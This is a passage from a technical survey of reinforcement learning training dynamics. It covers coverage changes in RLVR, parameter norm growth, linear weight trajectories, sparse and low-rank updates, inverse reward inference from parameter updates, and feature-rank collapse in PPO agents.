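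Training can also enable a model to solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by noting that the chance of getting every step right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at things it could already do, but a few hundred samples from the base model would almost certainly not have included a full solution.

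*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that a model becomes able to solve some problems and unable to solve others during the same run, with the losses increasingly offsetting the gains. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. This suggests that the narrowing comes largely from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports instead that early training narrows coverage and prolonged training expands it. Wu and colleagues' DAPO run showed the opposite pattern on AIME 2025.

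The clearest expansion of coverage comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which describes a model that writes formal specifications for programs, trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not and failed only one that the starting model had solved, which raised coverage from 85.7% to 96.3%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains in pass@1 and pass@256, but its training method includes guidance from a teacher on hard problems, so the new solutions may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

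Solution coverage changes less predictably during training than single-attempt accuracy. It often falls in long training runs on mathematics, but whether it rises or falls depends on the starting model, the task and the choice of training problems.

### A preference between two correct answers

Even if a model still solves a problem, it may come to solve it in fewer ways. Suppose that it uses method A 40% of the time and method B 20% of the time, both correct, and gives a wrong answer otherwise. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For a policy-gradient learner with one logit per answer, the average change in the logit of answer $i$ is proportional to

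$$p_i\,(r_i - J),$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $J$ the average reward, here 0.6. Method A's logit rises by 0.16 units and method B's by 0.08. The gap between them keeps widening until the model stops making mistakes. With small updates, by the time accuracy reaches 98%, method A accounts for 86% of the correct answers, up from 67%.

The late-to-early log ratio is then +0.7 for method A, −0.4 for method B and −3.0 for the wrong answer. An observer would correctly infer that the wrong answer is worst, but would also infer a preference for A over B that is not in the reward. Real language models share weights between answers, so their ratios will differ, but the calculation shows how the starting model's bias toward one method can look like part of the goal.

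Pooling runs would not reveal this mistake, because every run from the same starting model leans towards A. A random-reward run would not reveal it either, because the average change under a random reward is zero, so the lean does not grow systematically. The experimenter would have to change the starting model, for example by first fine-tuning it to prefer method B. If the same reward then produced a model that nearly always used B, the apparent preference for A came from the original starting model.

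## Parameter norm growth and steady weight movement

Training changes a learner's behaviour only by changing its network's weights. An observer with the checkpoints can measure those changes without collecting any behaviour. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates. The parameter norm, $\|\theta_t\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The distance from the start, $\|\theta_t - \theta_0\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights.

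The norm and the distance can behave quite differently. If a network with two weights goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), it has moved a distance of 1.4, but its norm is 5 at both ends. If it goes to (0, 0) instead, the distance is 5 and the norm falls to zero. With $\Delta = \theta_t - \theta_0$, the general relation is

$$\|\theta_t\|^2 = \|\theta_0\|^2 + 2\,\theta_0\cdot\Delta + \|\Delta\|^2.$$

A pretrained language model starts with large weights, and reinforcement learning moves them only slightly. If the norm of the weights is 100 and they move by 1 at a right angle to their starting position, the norm rises to 100.005. For such a model, the distance and direction of the movement are much more useful to an observer than the norm. In a game agent that starts from small random weights, the norm can grow a lot.

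### Why norms grow

Random steps alone are enough to increase the norm. If updates are independent, average zero and have a typical length of $s$, the cross terms cancel on average and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_t\|^2 = \|\theta_0\|^2 + t s^2.$$

A million weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 have a norm of 20. After 10,000 random steps of length 0.1, the weights are typically a distance of 10 from where they started, and their norm is about 22.4. With so many weights, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the current weights, so the norm grows by about this much in practically every run.

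Normalisation layers make the growth more systematic. A normalisation layer rescales the signals passing through it to a standard size, so doubling all the weights just before it has no effect on the output. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, describe such weights as scale-invariant: $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives $\theta \cdot \nabla f(\theta) = 0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

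$$\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\theta_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

The norm can't fall under plain gradient steps, whatever the reward. If the weights have a norm of 10 and the step has length 1, the new norm is $\sqrt{101}$, or 10.05. As the norm grows, the gradient shrinks in inverse proportion, which slows further growth. If the gradient would otherwise keep a constant size, the norm eventually rises with the fourth root of the number of updates, so doubling it takes 16 times as much training. If the optimiser instead makes every step the same length, the norm rises with the square root. (Popular optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately and average over recent gradients, so their steps are only roughly perpendicular.)

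A policy can need larger weights as it becomes more certain. With two actions, the better action has a probability of 90% when its logit is 2.2 higher than the other's, 99% when it is 4.6 higher and 99.9% when it is 6.9 higher. If that action always earns more, the gradient is nonzero at every finite gap. The network can widen the gap by increasing the size of its last layer's weights or its features, or it can leave their sizes unchanged and align the features more closely with those weights.

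*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives one reason why such sharpening spreads across a language model. The last layer turns a vector of features into a logit for each token. When an update raises a token's logit in one context, the change to the last layer also raises it in other contexts with similar features. Features in different contexts were quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 means identical direction). The model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so rewarding them sharpens its predictions in general. This argument applies to positive rewards. In methods that score answers relative to the average, training on a below-average answer makes its tokens less likely.

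Tomihari also found that, early in training, the last layer covered a larger share of its eventual distance from its starting weights than the other layers did. The last layer's norm need not have grown, because weights can move without their norm increasing.

### Growing norms and failing learners

Researchers first studied norm growth in reinforcement learning as a possible cause of plasticity loss, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn new things. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes growing norms as a common problem in deep reinforcement learning networks, associated with worse performance. One proposed explanation is that larger weights saturate the network's units, which then stop responding to changes in their input. Another is that larger weights make the training objective more sharply curved, so that ordinary training steps become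 unstable.

Lyle and colleagues deliberately caused the problem in an image classifier. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for the CIFAR-10 images, then drew new random labels and continued, 500 times in all. The norm grew and performance on later tasks fell, both with and without layer normalisation. The network's sensitivity to weight changes rose to unstable levels without layer normalisation and fell sharply with it. When the researchers returned the weights of the normalised network to their original norm after every task, it kept learning as well as a new network. In the two networks whose weights weren't rescaled, a larger norm was therefore not a sign of skill. Memorising the labels was still a real objective, even though they were random, so the experiment isn't quite equivalent to training on a random reward.

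Norm growth damages the normalised network by lowering the effective learning rate, which is how far an update turns the weights relative to their size. Doubling the norm divides this rate by four for plain gradient steps and by two for steps of fixed length. Some slowing can help, and Lyle and colleagues found that agents which learn by estimating the value of each action depend on it, because they can learn some parts of the value function only at a small effective rate. They argue that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, often hurts these agents badly because it keeps the norm down and the effective rate too high.

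The Normalize-and-Project method adds normalisation layers and periodically resets each layer to its initial norm, so the engineer can set the learning rate directly. On a sequence of Atari games, it outperformed newly initialised copies of Rainbow, a standard value-based agent, after 400 million frames. Scores can therefore improve without growth in parameter norms.

Weight decay also makes the direction of the norm depend on the settings. Suppose every step has length $\eta$ and is perpendicular to the weights, and the decay also multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Each update adds about $\eta^2$ to the squared norm and removes about $2\eta\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. These balance at

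$$\|\theta\|^2 = \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}.$$

The norm grows towards this level if it starts below it and shrinks if it starts above it. Two learners with the same reward could therefore have norms moving in opposite directions, so an observer who watches many runs would have reason to doubt that the norm is a goal.

### Straight lines in RLVR

In language models, the steadiest changes are in direction, with individual weights often moving along nearly straight lines. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, measured this in 13 settings, 12 with reinforcement learning and one with supervised fine-tuning for comparison. The reinforcement learning runs covered models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, three algorithms (GRPO, REINFORCE++ and GSPO), several learning rates, and mathematics and instruction-following data.

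They fitted a straight line to each weight's value across checkpoints and calculated $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation over time that the line accounts for. They did the same for the log-probabilities of tokens. To keep the text constant, they took 64 solutions per AIME 2024 problem from the base model and calculated the probability each checkpoint gave every token, given the preceding tokens.

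| | 12 RLVR runs | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Median $R^2$, weights | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Weights with $R^2$ above 0.7 | 70% to 82% | 26% |
| Median $R^2$, token log-probabilities | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Tokens with $R^2$ above 0.7 | 61% to 74% | 21% |

The supervised run is a weak control because it differed from the RLVR runs in more than the training method. It used a different base model and dataset, and its learning rate was 0.001, compared with 0.000001 in most of the RLVR runs. The percentages also exclude weights that never changed.

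A weight can have an $R^2$ of about 0.7 even when much of its movement is random. If a weight takes many independent random steps and ends at a typical distance of 1 from its start, its expected variance over time is 1/6. The best straight line accounts for a variance of 1/10, or 60% of the total, even though there is no trend. If the weight also drifts steadily by a total of 1 over the run, the line accounts for 73%. The RLVR medians are good evidence of a persistent direction, but they are compatible with a lot of random movement around it. The supervised run's median is no higher than random steps might produce.

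The tokens "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable during training, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became steadily less probable. The tokens whose probabilities changed most also tended to change most linearly. The probabilities of tokens inside calculations, such as the digits of a long division, mostly changed little.

This is close to the case where time labels are most misleading. If every token's log-probability changes at its own constant rate, the log ratio between any two checkpoints is the same function of the text, multiplied by the number of steps between them. For example, a token that gains 0.001 per step has a log ratio of 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 1,000. One score can then sort text by stage of training, as the opening section showed. The observer would infer a reward for writing "wait", with the same relative size whether the checkpoints are 100 or 1,000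 steps apart, although the actual reward depends only on the final answer. More checkpoints would make the observer more confident without correcting the mistake.

### Where the straight lines come from

Wang and colleagues tested and rejected three explanations for the straight lines: that the weights hardly move, that momentum in the AdamW optimiser smooths their path, and that earlier supervised training left the model in an unusually simple region. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average $R^2$ above 0.7. A run with plain stochastic gradient descent had a median $R^2$ of 0.81, and a run that started directly from the base version of Qwen3-8B, without that supervised training, had the highest median of all, 0.87.

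In a run with ten times the usual learning rate, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 0.42 to 0.32, yet the median $R^2$ for the weights was 0.84, almost the same as in the successful run. This matters for the question of goals because an observer can't judge how well training is going from how straight the weights' path is.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path of the weights mainly to noisy rewards. In RLVR, every token in an answer shares the credit or blame for the final result, so training can make a sensible step less likely because of a later mistake. Over many answers these errors mostly cancel, leaving a push towards patterns that often appear in successful ones. Individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of movement. If the correlation were exactly 0.03 and every step had the same length, the steady movement would be as large as the accumulated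 noise after about 1,100 updates.

To test the explanation, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the sign of the loss. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58 when they reversed individual tokens and to 0.57 when they reversed whole sequences. It fell again when they added more noise. Noise therefore made the path straighter, but not as straight as in any of the RLVR runs, so something else must contribute.

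Their mathematical argument points to what that might be. Suppose the gradient of each answer's log-probability hardly changes during training, which is the "lazy training" assumption. They prove that the GRPO gradient then stays close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v_R, \qquad v_R = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(\tau) \,\big|\, \tau \text{ is successful}\big],$$

where $p$ is the current success rate. The direction $v_R$ is fixed at the start, and the factor in front stays between 0.5 and 2 while the success rate is between 20% and 80%. The possible deviation grows with the distance from the starting weights. This proof concerns the average gradient and doesn't use noise at all. It depends on small movement, which sits awkwardly with the claim that small movement isn't the main cause.

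The formula also implies, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that $v_R$ is zero when rewards are random, because success is then independent of the answer. The two-action learner with random rewards had no average push for the same reason. An idealised learner would then have no steady direction, though its norm and distance would still grow. Straight movement is therefore better evidence of an informative reward than distance is, but a bias in the update rule can also make the weights move steadily in one direction, as with KL growth.

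Even when the reward determines the direction, $v_R$ contains whatever is more common in successful answers than in the model's answers overall. The word "wait" might become more common because checking an answer helps, or because the word tends to accompany something else that helps. The straight line would look the same in both cases.

### Extending the line

If training follows a line, an engineer can skip some of it by continuing the line. Wang and colleagues did this for the weights by taking two checkpoints $t_0$ and $t_1$ and calculating

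$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \frac{t' - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0})$$

for a later step $t'$. Starting from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved until about step 900 and then declined. Small errors in the estimated direction grow with the length of the extrapolation. The line also goes on forever, while any improvement in accuracy has to stop.

Alternating real training with extrapolation worked better. With cycles of 20 real and 100 extrapolated steps, a model passed 0.38 on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training, a speedup of 6.1 times. Reaching 0.40 took 900 real steps with cycles of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps, a speedup of only 1.6 times. The next table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark for the same number of real steps.

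| Real training steps | Ordinary training | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4211 | 0.4382 |
| 400 | 0.4352 | 0.4560 |
| 800 | 0.4477 | 0.4663 |
| 1,200 | 0.4585 | 0.4683 |

The mathematics scores improved every time, while the coding score rose twice and fell twice.

Extrapolating the model's logits instead of its weights directly tests reward extrapolation. If $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the two checkpoints' policies, multiplying the change in logits by $\alpha$ gives, for each token, a policy proportional to $\pi_0(\pi_1/\pi_0)^{\alpha}$. This policy has the same form as the one derived in the section on KL divergence for an agent that takes the log ratio as its reward, with a KL penalty of $1/\alpha$. The extrapolated model scored 0.446 on AIME 2024 and 0.333 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.419 and 0.314 for ordinary training. Its coding score rose from 0.179 to 0.198, but ordinary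 training scored at least 0.27 on the same benchmark in the comparison with alternating cycles, so this gain may only reflect a poor baseline.

These results show that the direction of movement contained useful information about the task. But the researchers had trained with an informative reward and used a validation set to choose how far to extrapolate. Someone with neither could still extrapolate, but wouldn't know whether the result was useful. Wang and colleagues also saw the weights stop moving linearly near entropy collapse, though they don't know which happens first. They expect that changing the training problems partway through a run would also disrupt the linear movement.

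### Few weights and one main direction

Most weights don't appear to move at all. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

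A weight counts as "unchanged" here if its two saved values differ by at most 0.00001. The models store weights in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding may erase smaller changes. Rounding doesn't fully explain the sparsity, since supervised fine-tuning changes most weights in the same format. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that reinforcement learning trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability, which requires smaller changes. They found that KL penalties and gradient clipping made little difference.

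In another test, they retrained two models from the start while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The retrained models matched the originals to within 0.0001 on every weight, and one scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for its original. Which weights change depends on the model as well as the task. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. An observer can't identify the goal from which weights changed without knowing which weights tend to change in the same model under other rewards.

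The changes are scattered so widely that the update matrices have almost full rank. Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that it was over 99% of the maximum. This seems to conflict with the results of Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They split each update matrix into a sum of single-direction (rank-1) pieces, scaled the largest piece up to the size of the whole update, and added only that piece to the base model. The resulting model recovered 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance on average. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning needed many more pieces.

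The two findings are compatible because rank counts every component equally, however small. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found one large component and a long tail of smaller ones that together make up most of the update. Without the rescaling, the largest component was too small to have much effect.

Cai and colleagues also report linear dynamics, but their main fit relates the direction of the largest piece to the model's accuracy at each checkpoint, with an average $R^2$ of 0.91. Wang and colleagues instead relate weights to training steps. A direction vector has thousands of entries and a run has few checkpoints, so a close fit to accuracy is easier to get than a close fit to time. Accuracy also rises with time, so Cai and colleagues' fit can't distinguish a relationship with accuracy from one with time.

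The tail contains more than noise. Ye and colleagues trained models on a number puzzle and replaced the accumulated update with its largest component every ten steps. Training reward was much lower than in ordinary runs, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. Part of the movement in ordinary training had therefore raised training reward without improving test accuracy much. But removing the tail once after training lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 78.2 to 74.6 and its safety score from 77.4 to 73.2. An observer who kept only the largest component would miss behaviour that training had changed or preserved.

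### Reading a reward from parameter updates

Some inverse methods use weight changes as their evidence. Ramponi and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \sum_k \omega_k \phi_k(s,a)$. In a grid world, a feature might be 1 in the blue area and 0 elsewhere. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of $\psi_k(\theta)$, the expected discounted total of each feature under the current policy. A learner that follows the gradient of its return makes the update

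$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t \sum_k \omega_k \nabla_\theta \psi_k(\theta_t).$$

Each feature pushes the parameters in its own direction, and its reward weight $\omega_k$ sets how strongly. The observer calculates these pushes, then uses least squares to find the weights that best reproduce the actual updates. If the directions differ enough, only one set of weights fits best, and a single update can be enough to find it with exact gradients and learning rates.

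If the observer only has trajectories, it first trains an imitation of the learner at each stage and uses the imitation's parameters instead. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. In a grid world with five coloured areas worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0, this recovered the weights for a policy-gradient learner, and also for Q-learning and two other learners that don't follow the gradient directly. It also found useful rewards for two simulated robots, Reacher and Hopper, from learning steps 10 to 20. (The researchers skipped earlier steps as too noisy.)

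For Hopper, the only candidate features were forward movement and action size, so the method couldn't have mistaken repetition or low entropy for the goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* removes this protection by replacing the fixed features with a neural network that can assign a reward to any state. Its method clones a policy from each group of neighbouring trajectories and fits the rewards to the differences between successive clones.

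Fitting a reward to the updates handles random movement better than using time labels does. If the true reward is zero and the updates are noise that averages zero, each update suggests a different reward, and the least-squares estimate shrinks towards zero, typically in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a systematic force that the observer's model leaves out.

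### Weight decay mistaken for a reward

Weight decay is such a force, and one parameter is enough to show its effect. Let a learner choose right with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and left otherwise. Going right earns $\omega$ and going left earns nothing, so the gradient of the return is $\omega\,p(1-p)$. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\big(\omega\,p(1-p) - \lambda\theta\big).$$

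An observer who doesn't know about the decay divides the update by $\alpha\,p(1-p)$ and gets

$$\hat\omega = \omega - \frac{\lambda\theta}{p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose that both actions have zero reward, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\theta = 2$. The learner goes right 88% of the time, and decay is slowly moving that figure back towards 50%. The observer infers a reward of −0.19 for going right. If $\theta$ were −2, it would infer +0.19. In both cases, the observer concludes that the learner prefers the action it takes less often.

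The observer can also miss a real preference. If going right actually earns 0.19, the push from the reward and the pull from the decay cancel at $\theta = 2$. The learner stays there and goes right 88% of the time, but because $\theta$ isn't moving, the observer concludes that the learner has no preference.

An observer who suspects weight decay can add $-\theta_t$ to the list of pushes and estimate $\lambda$ along with the reward. This takes updates at two values of $\theta$, such as 1 and 2, because a single update gives one equation with two unknowns. The two equations are independent because the ratio of the decay to the reward's push, $\lambda\theta/[\omega\,p(1-p)]$, changes with $\theta$, and the factor $\theta/[p(1-p)]$ rises from 5.1 at $\theta = 1$ to 19.0 at $\theta = 2$. In a large network, the observer needs the learner's actual weights to make this correction, because a cloned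 policy may behave the same way with quite different weights, which decay would pull in a different direction.

### Larger weights with the same behaviour

Two networks can differ greatly in norm and still make identical decisions. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c$ too. For two adjacent layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no biases,

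$$\frac{1}{c}W_2\,\text{ReLU}(c\,W_1 x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

The squared norm, however, changes from $\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$ to $c^2\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2/c^2$. If each layer has a single weight of 1, the norm is 1.4. With $c = 10$, the weights become 10 and 0.1 and the norm is 10. With $c = 1{,}000$, the norm is 1,000. Each input produces the same output in all three cases.

Ordinary training doesn't usually move weights along this path. Rescaling doesn't change the output, so differentiating with respect to $c$ gives $W_1\cdot\nabla_{W_1}f = W_2\cdot\nabla_{W_2}f$. Very small gradient steps therefore change the squared norms of the two layers by the same amount, whereas rescaling raises one and lowers the other. Larger steps and optimisers such as Adam can break this balance. A rising norm may well accompany changes in behaviour, but the norm alone doesn't determine the behaviour.

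T-REX cannot infer a reward for the norm, because the same trajectory can come from a network with a norm of 1.4 or 1,000. At most, it could infer a reward for a side effect of larger weights, such as more decisive actions.

An observer who studies the parameters could still conclude that the learner wants larger weights. This hypothesis doesn't help predict the agent's actions, because an agent with that goal could rescale its layers indefinitely without acting differently. Weight decay adds a penalty on the norm to the training objective, but knowing this wouldn't help predict a robot's movements. Distance from the starting weights has the same weakness, since rescaling increases it too. KL divergence from the initial policy avoids this problem because it compares action probabilities, which rescaling doesn't change.

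## Collapse of feature rank

A neural network turns each state into a list of numbers, its features, before it computes action probabilities or values. If two states have the same features, the network gives them the same output. Feature rank measures how many independent directions the features vary in. In many reinforcement learning agents, this rank falls during training, sometimes until the agent can no longer distinguish between states.

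### Measuring the rank

Take a batch of $N$ states and record the outputs of the last hidden layer, which has $D$ units. This gives the feature matrix $\Phi$, with a row for each state and a column for each unit. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots \ge \sigma_D$ measure how far the rows spread out in each of $D$ perpendicular directions. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, mainly use the approximate rank, the smallest number of directions that together account for more than 99% of the variance:

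$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\right\}.$$

The squares measure spread around zero, which equals variance only if the features average zero. If four directions account for 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the variance, two directions cover 98% and three cover 99.5%, so the rank is 3. If the shares change to 97%, 2.5%, 0.4% and 0.1%, two directions cover 99.5% and the rank is 2.

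Other researchers use different formulas. One common version, srank, applies the 99% threshold to the singular values without squaring them. Studies of language models often take the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, which needs no threshold. These measures can disagree about the same change:

| Measure | Shares of 90, 8, 1.5, 0.5 | Shares of 97, 2.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate rank | 3 | 2 |
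| srank | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy-based rank | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Moalla and colleagues tracked five measures in their runs and found average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99, depending on the pair.

Feature rank also differs from the rank of a weight update. Cai and colleagues found that one component dominates weight updates in language models. Adding a rank-1 update to a linear layer changes the exact rank of the layer's output by at most 1.

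### Why rank falls

Researchers first studied falling rank in value-based agents, which estimate the return from each action. The network learns by bootstrapping, which means its training targets are the observed reward plus its own earlier estimate of the return that follows. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that srank fell after an initial learning period in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. When agents trained on a fixed Atari dataset, srank often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units, and performance generally fell too.

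Their control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse. Rank still fell when they reinitialized the network before each round of fitting, and when the network only evaluated one fixed policy. It did not collapse when they used complete observed returns as targets.

A simplified version of their argument shows how repeated fitting can have this effect. Suppose each round keeps a fraction $s$ of the previous estimate along some direction and adds the reward again. After $k$ rounds, the reward's contribution along that direction is multiplied by $1 + s + \ldots + s^{k-1}$. If $s$ is 0.9 for one direction and 0.5 for another, both factors start at 1, but the first approaches 10 and the second approaches 2. The first direction's share of the total squared size rises from half to about 96%.

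Bootstrapping can't directly explain a fall in a policy network's rank, because the network doesn't fit its own value estimates. But its training data change as the agent improves and visits different states. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) studied a more general problem, that a network fitting one target after another becomes worse at fitting new ones. To measure this capacity loss, an experimenter trains a copy of each checkpoint on an unrelated target, such as the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and records the error that remains after a fixed number of steps.

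Lyle, Rowland and Dabney also measured feature rank across 57 Atari games. In most games it declined after the first checkpoint, at 10 million frames, but in games with frequent rewards it tended to rise considerably early in training. When rewards are so rare that almost every target is zero, the network can fit the targets with hardly any features. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that agents in such environments could recover from this collapse, but only improved their policies after recovering.

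Rank can also fall because units die. A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative for every state in the batch. Its column in $\Phi$ is then all zeros, and no gradient from those states passes through it. The exact rank can't exceed the number of live units, but a layer of 512 units with a rank of 60 could lose half its units and keep the same rank. Live units can also lower the rank by becoming copies of each other. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) trained image classifiers on 40 tasks in succession and found more dead or duplicate units as effective rank and training accuracy fell.

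*Plasticine* (2025) describes the fraction of active units as a widely used measure of plasticity. However, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites evidence that the number of dead units does not reliably indicate lost plasticity. It also cites a study of widened agents in which a large share of the dormant units were in a single layer, so a count over the whole network can reflect a problem in that layer alone.

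### Rank and performance

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) found that low rank did not reliably mean poor performance in agents that learn from fixed datasets, so an engineer could not rely on rank to choose between agents without testing them. Rank and performance were positively related among agents with similar settings, but the relationship disappeared and almost reversed across a wider range of models and settings. Some agents with collapsed ranks performed as well as the best agents from the narrower comparison.

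Across 256 configurations on the games Asterix and Gravitar, rank correlated strongly with performance in networks with ReLU units but not in networks with tanh units, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67, and lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced it by about 54. An observer would therefore have to account for both settings before comparing the ranks of two learners.

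Rank didn't fall steadily either. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of deep Q-networks, a standard type of value-based agent. Rank first drops within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, without harming performance. It then rises and levels off as the agent learns more complex behaviour. If training continues long enough, rank can collapse again, often to 1, and performance often collapses with it. A low rank can therefore mean that training has barely begun or that it has gone on too long. The same ambiguity arose when learning rates differed, because agents with low rates were still in the first phase when those with high rates had reached the final collapse.

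### The collapse of PPO agents

Most of this evidence concerns value networks, but Moalla and colleagues studied the policy networks of PPO agents, which are closer to the learners in the T-REX experiments. They trained agents on six Atari games and on four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They tested each robot with tanh and with ReLU units, giving eight MuJoCo settings. The policy and value networks were separate, and their feature layers had 512 units for Atari and 64 for MuJoCo. Training lasted 100 million environment steps on Atari and 5 million on MuJoCo, with five random seeds per configuration.

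PPO collects a batch of experience and trains on it for several passes, called epochs, before collecting more. The researchers used 4, 6 or 8 epochs on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on MuJoCo, while keeping the learning rate constant. More epochs mean more updates on each batch, so the network can fit old experience more closely before the data change.

The norm of the pre-activations, the feature layer's values before ReLU or tanh is applied, rose in every task. Unlike the weight norm, it measures signals inside the network. It can also reveal growth that doesn't show up in the features, because a ReLU unit outputs zero however negative its input is. Moalla and colleagues found that the feature norm could stay stable while the pre-activation norm grew very large.

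The policy's feature rank eventually fell in five of the six Atari games and seven of the eight MuJoCo settings. Q\*bert was the Atari exception, apart from one run that collapsed at the start. Performance collapsed in three of the Atari games and three of the four robot tasks. More epochs made the pre-activation norm grow faster and the rank fall sooner, but agents on Phoenix and NameThisGame also collapsed with the standard four epochs when training continued for long enough.

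On Phoenix, the value network still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, so poor value features don't explain the failure there. In most environments, the value network's rank dropped only after performance had fallen and rewards had become rarer, but on Gravitar, where rewards are always rare, the value network collapsed first. Capacity loss rose in both networks, and very sharply in the policy network around the collapse.

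The researchers computed rank on states that the current policy visited. If an agent starts visiting a narrower range of states, its features can vary less even if the network hasn't changed. Running every checkpoint on the same states would separate this effect from changes in the network. The capacity tests, however, use fixed data, so a change in the visited states probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

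### High entropy and identical behaviour

A collapsed policy might be expected to pick one action with near certainty, but on Atari its entropy was high. The last layer computes its logits from the features $\phi(s)$, a weight matrix $W$ and constant biases $b$:

$$\pi(\cdot|s) = \text{softmax}\big(W\phi(s) + b\big).$$

If every unit in the feature layer is dead, $\phi(s) = 0$ and the policy is $\text{softmax}(b)$ in every state. Moalla and colleagues found that the resulting action probabilities were nearly uniform and had zero variance across states.

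For example, suppose a skilled agent goes left 90% of the time in one state and right 90% of the time in another. Its entropy is 0.33 nats in both states. If its features all go to zero and its biases are equal, it goes left half the time in both states and its entropy rises to 0.69 nats. An observer who tracked only entropy would think the agent had become more exploratory, when in fact it had stopped responding to the state. The language agents with stock reasoning also produced varied output that depended little on the input.

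Rank and entropy are therefore separate quantities. A policy can have zero entropy and still need varied features to choose the right action in each state. A policy with no live features has the lowest possible rank, and it could also have zero entropy if its biases were large enough to make it always choose the same action. An untrained agent may also act almost uniformly in every state, but it can still learn, whereas the collapsed agents couldn't recover.

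### Why clipping doesn't prevent it

PPO's clipping works on one sampled state and action at a time, so an update for one state can still change the policy in another. When rank is low, the features of different states point in similar directions, so updates for one state affect the others strongly.

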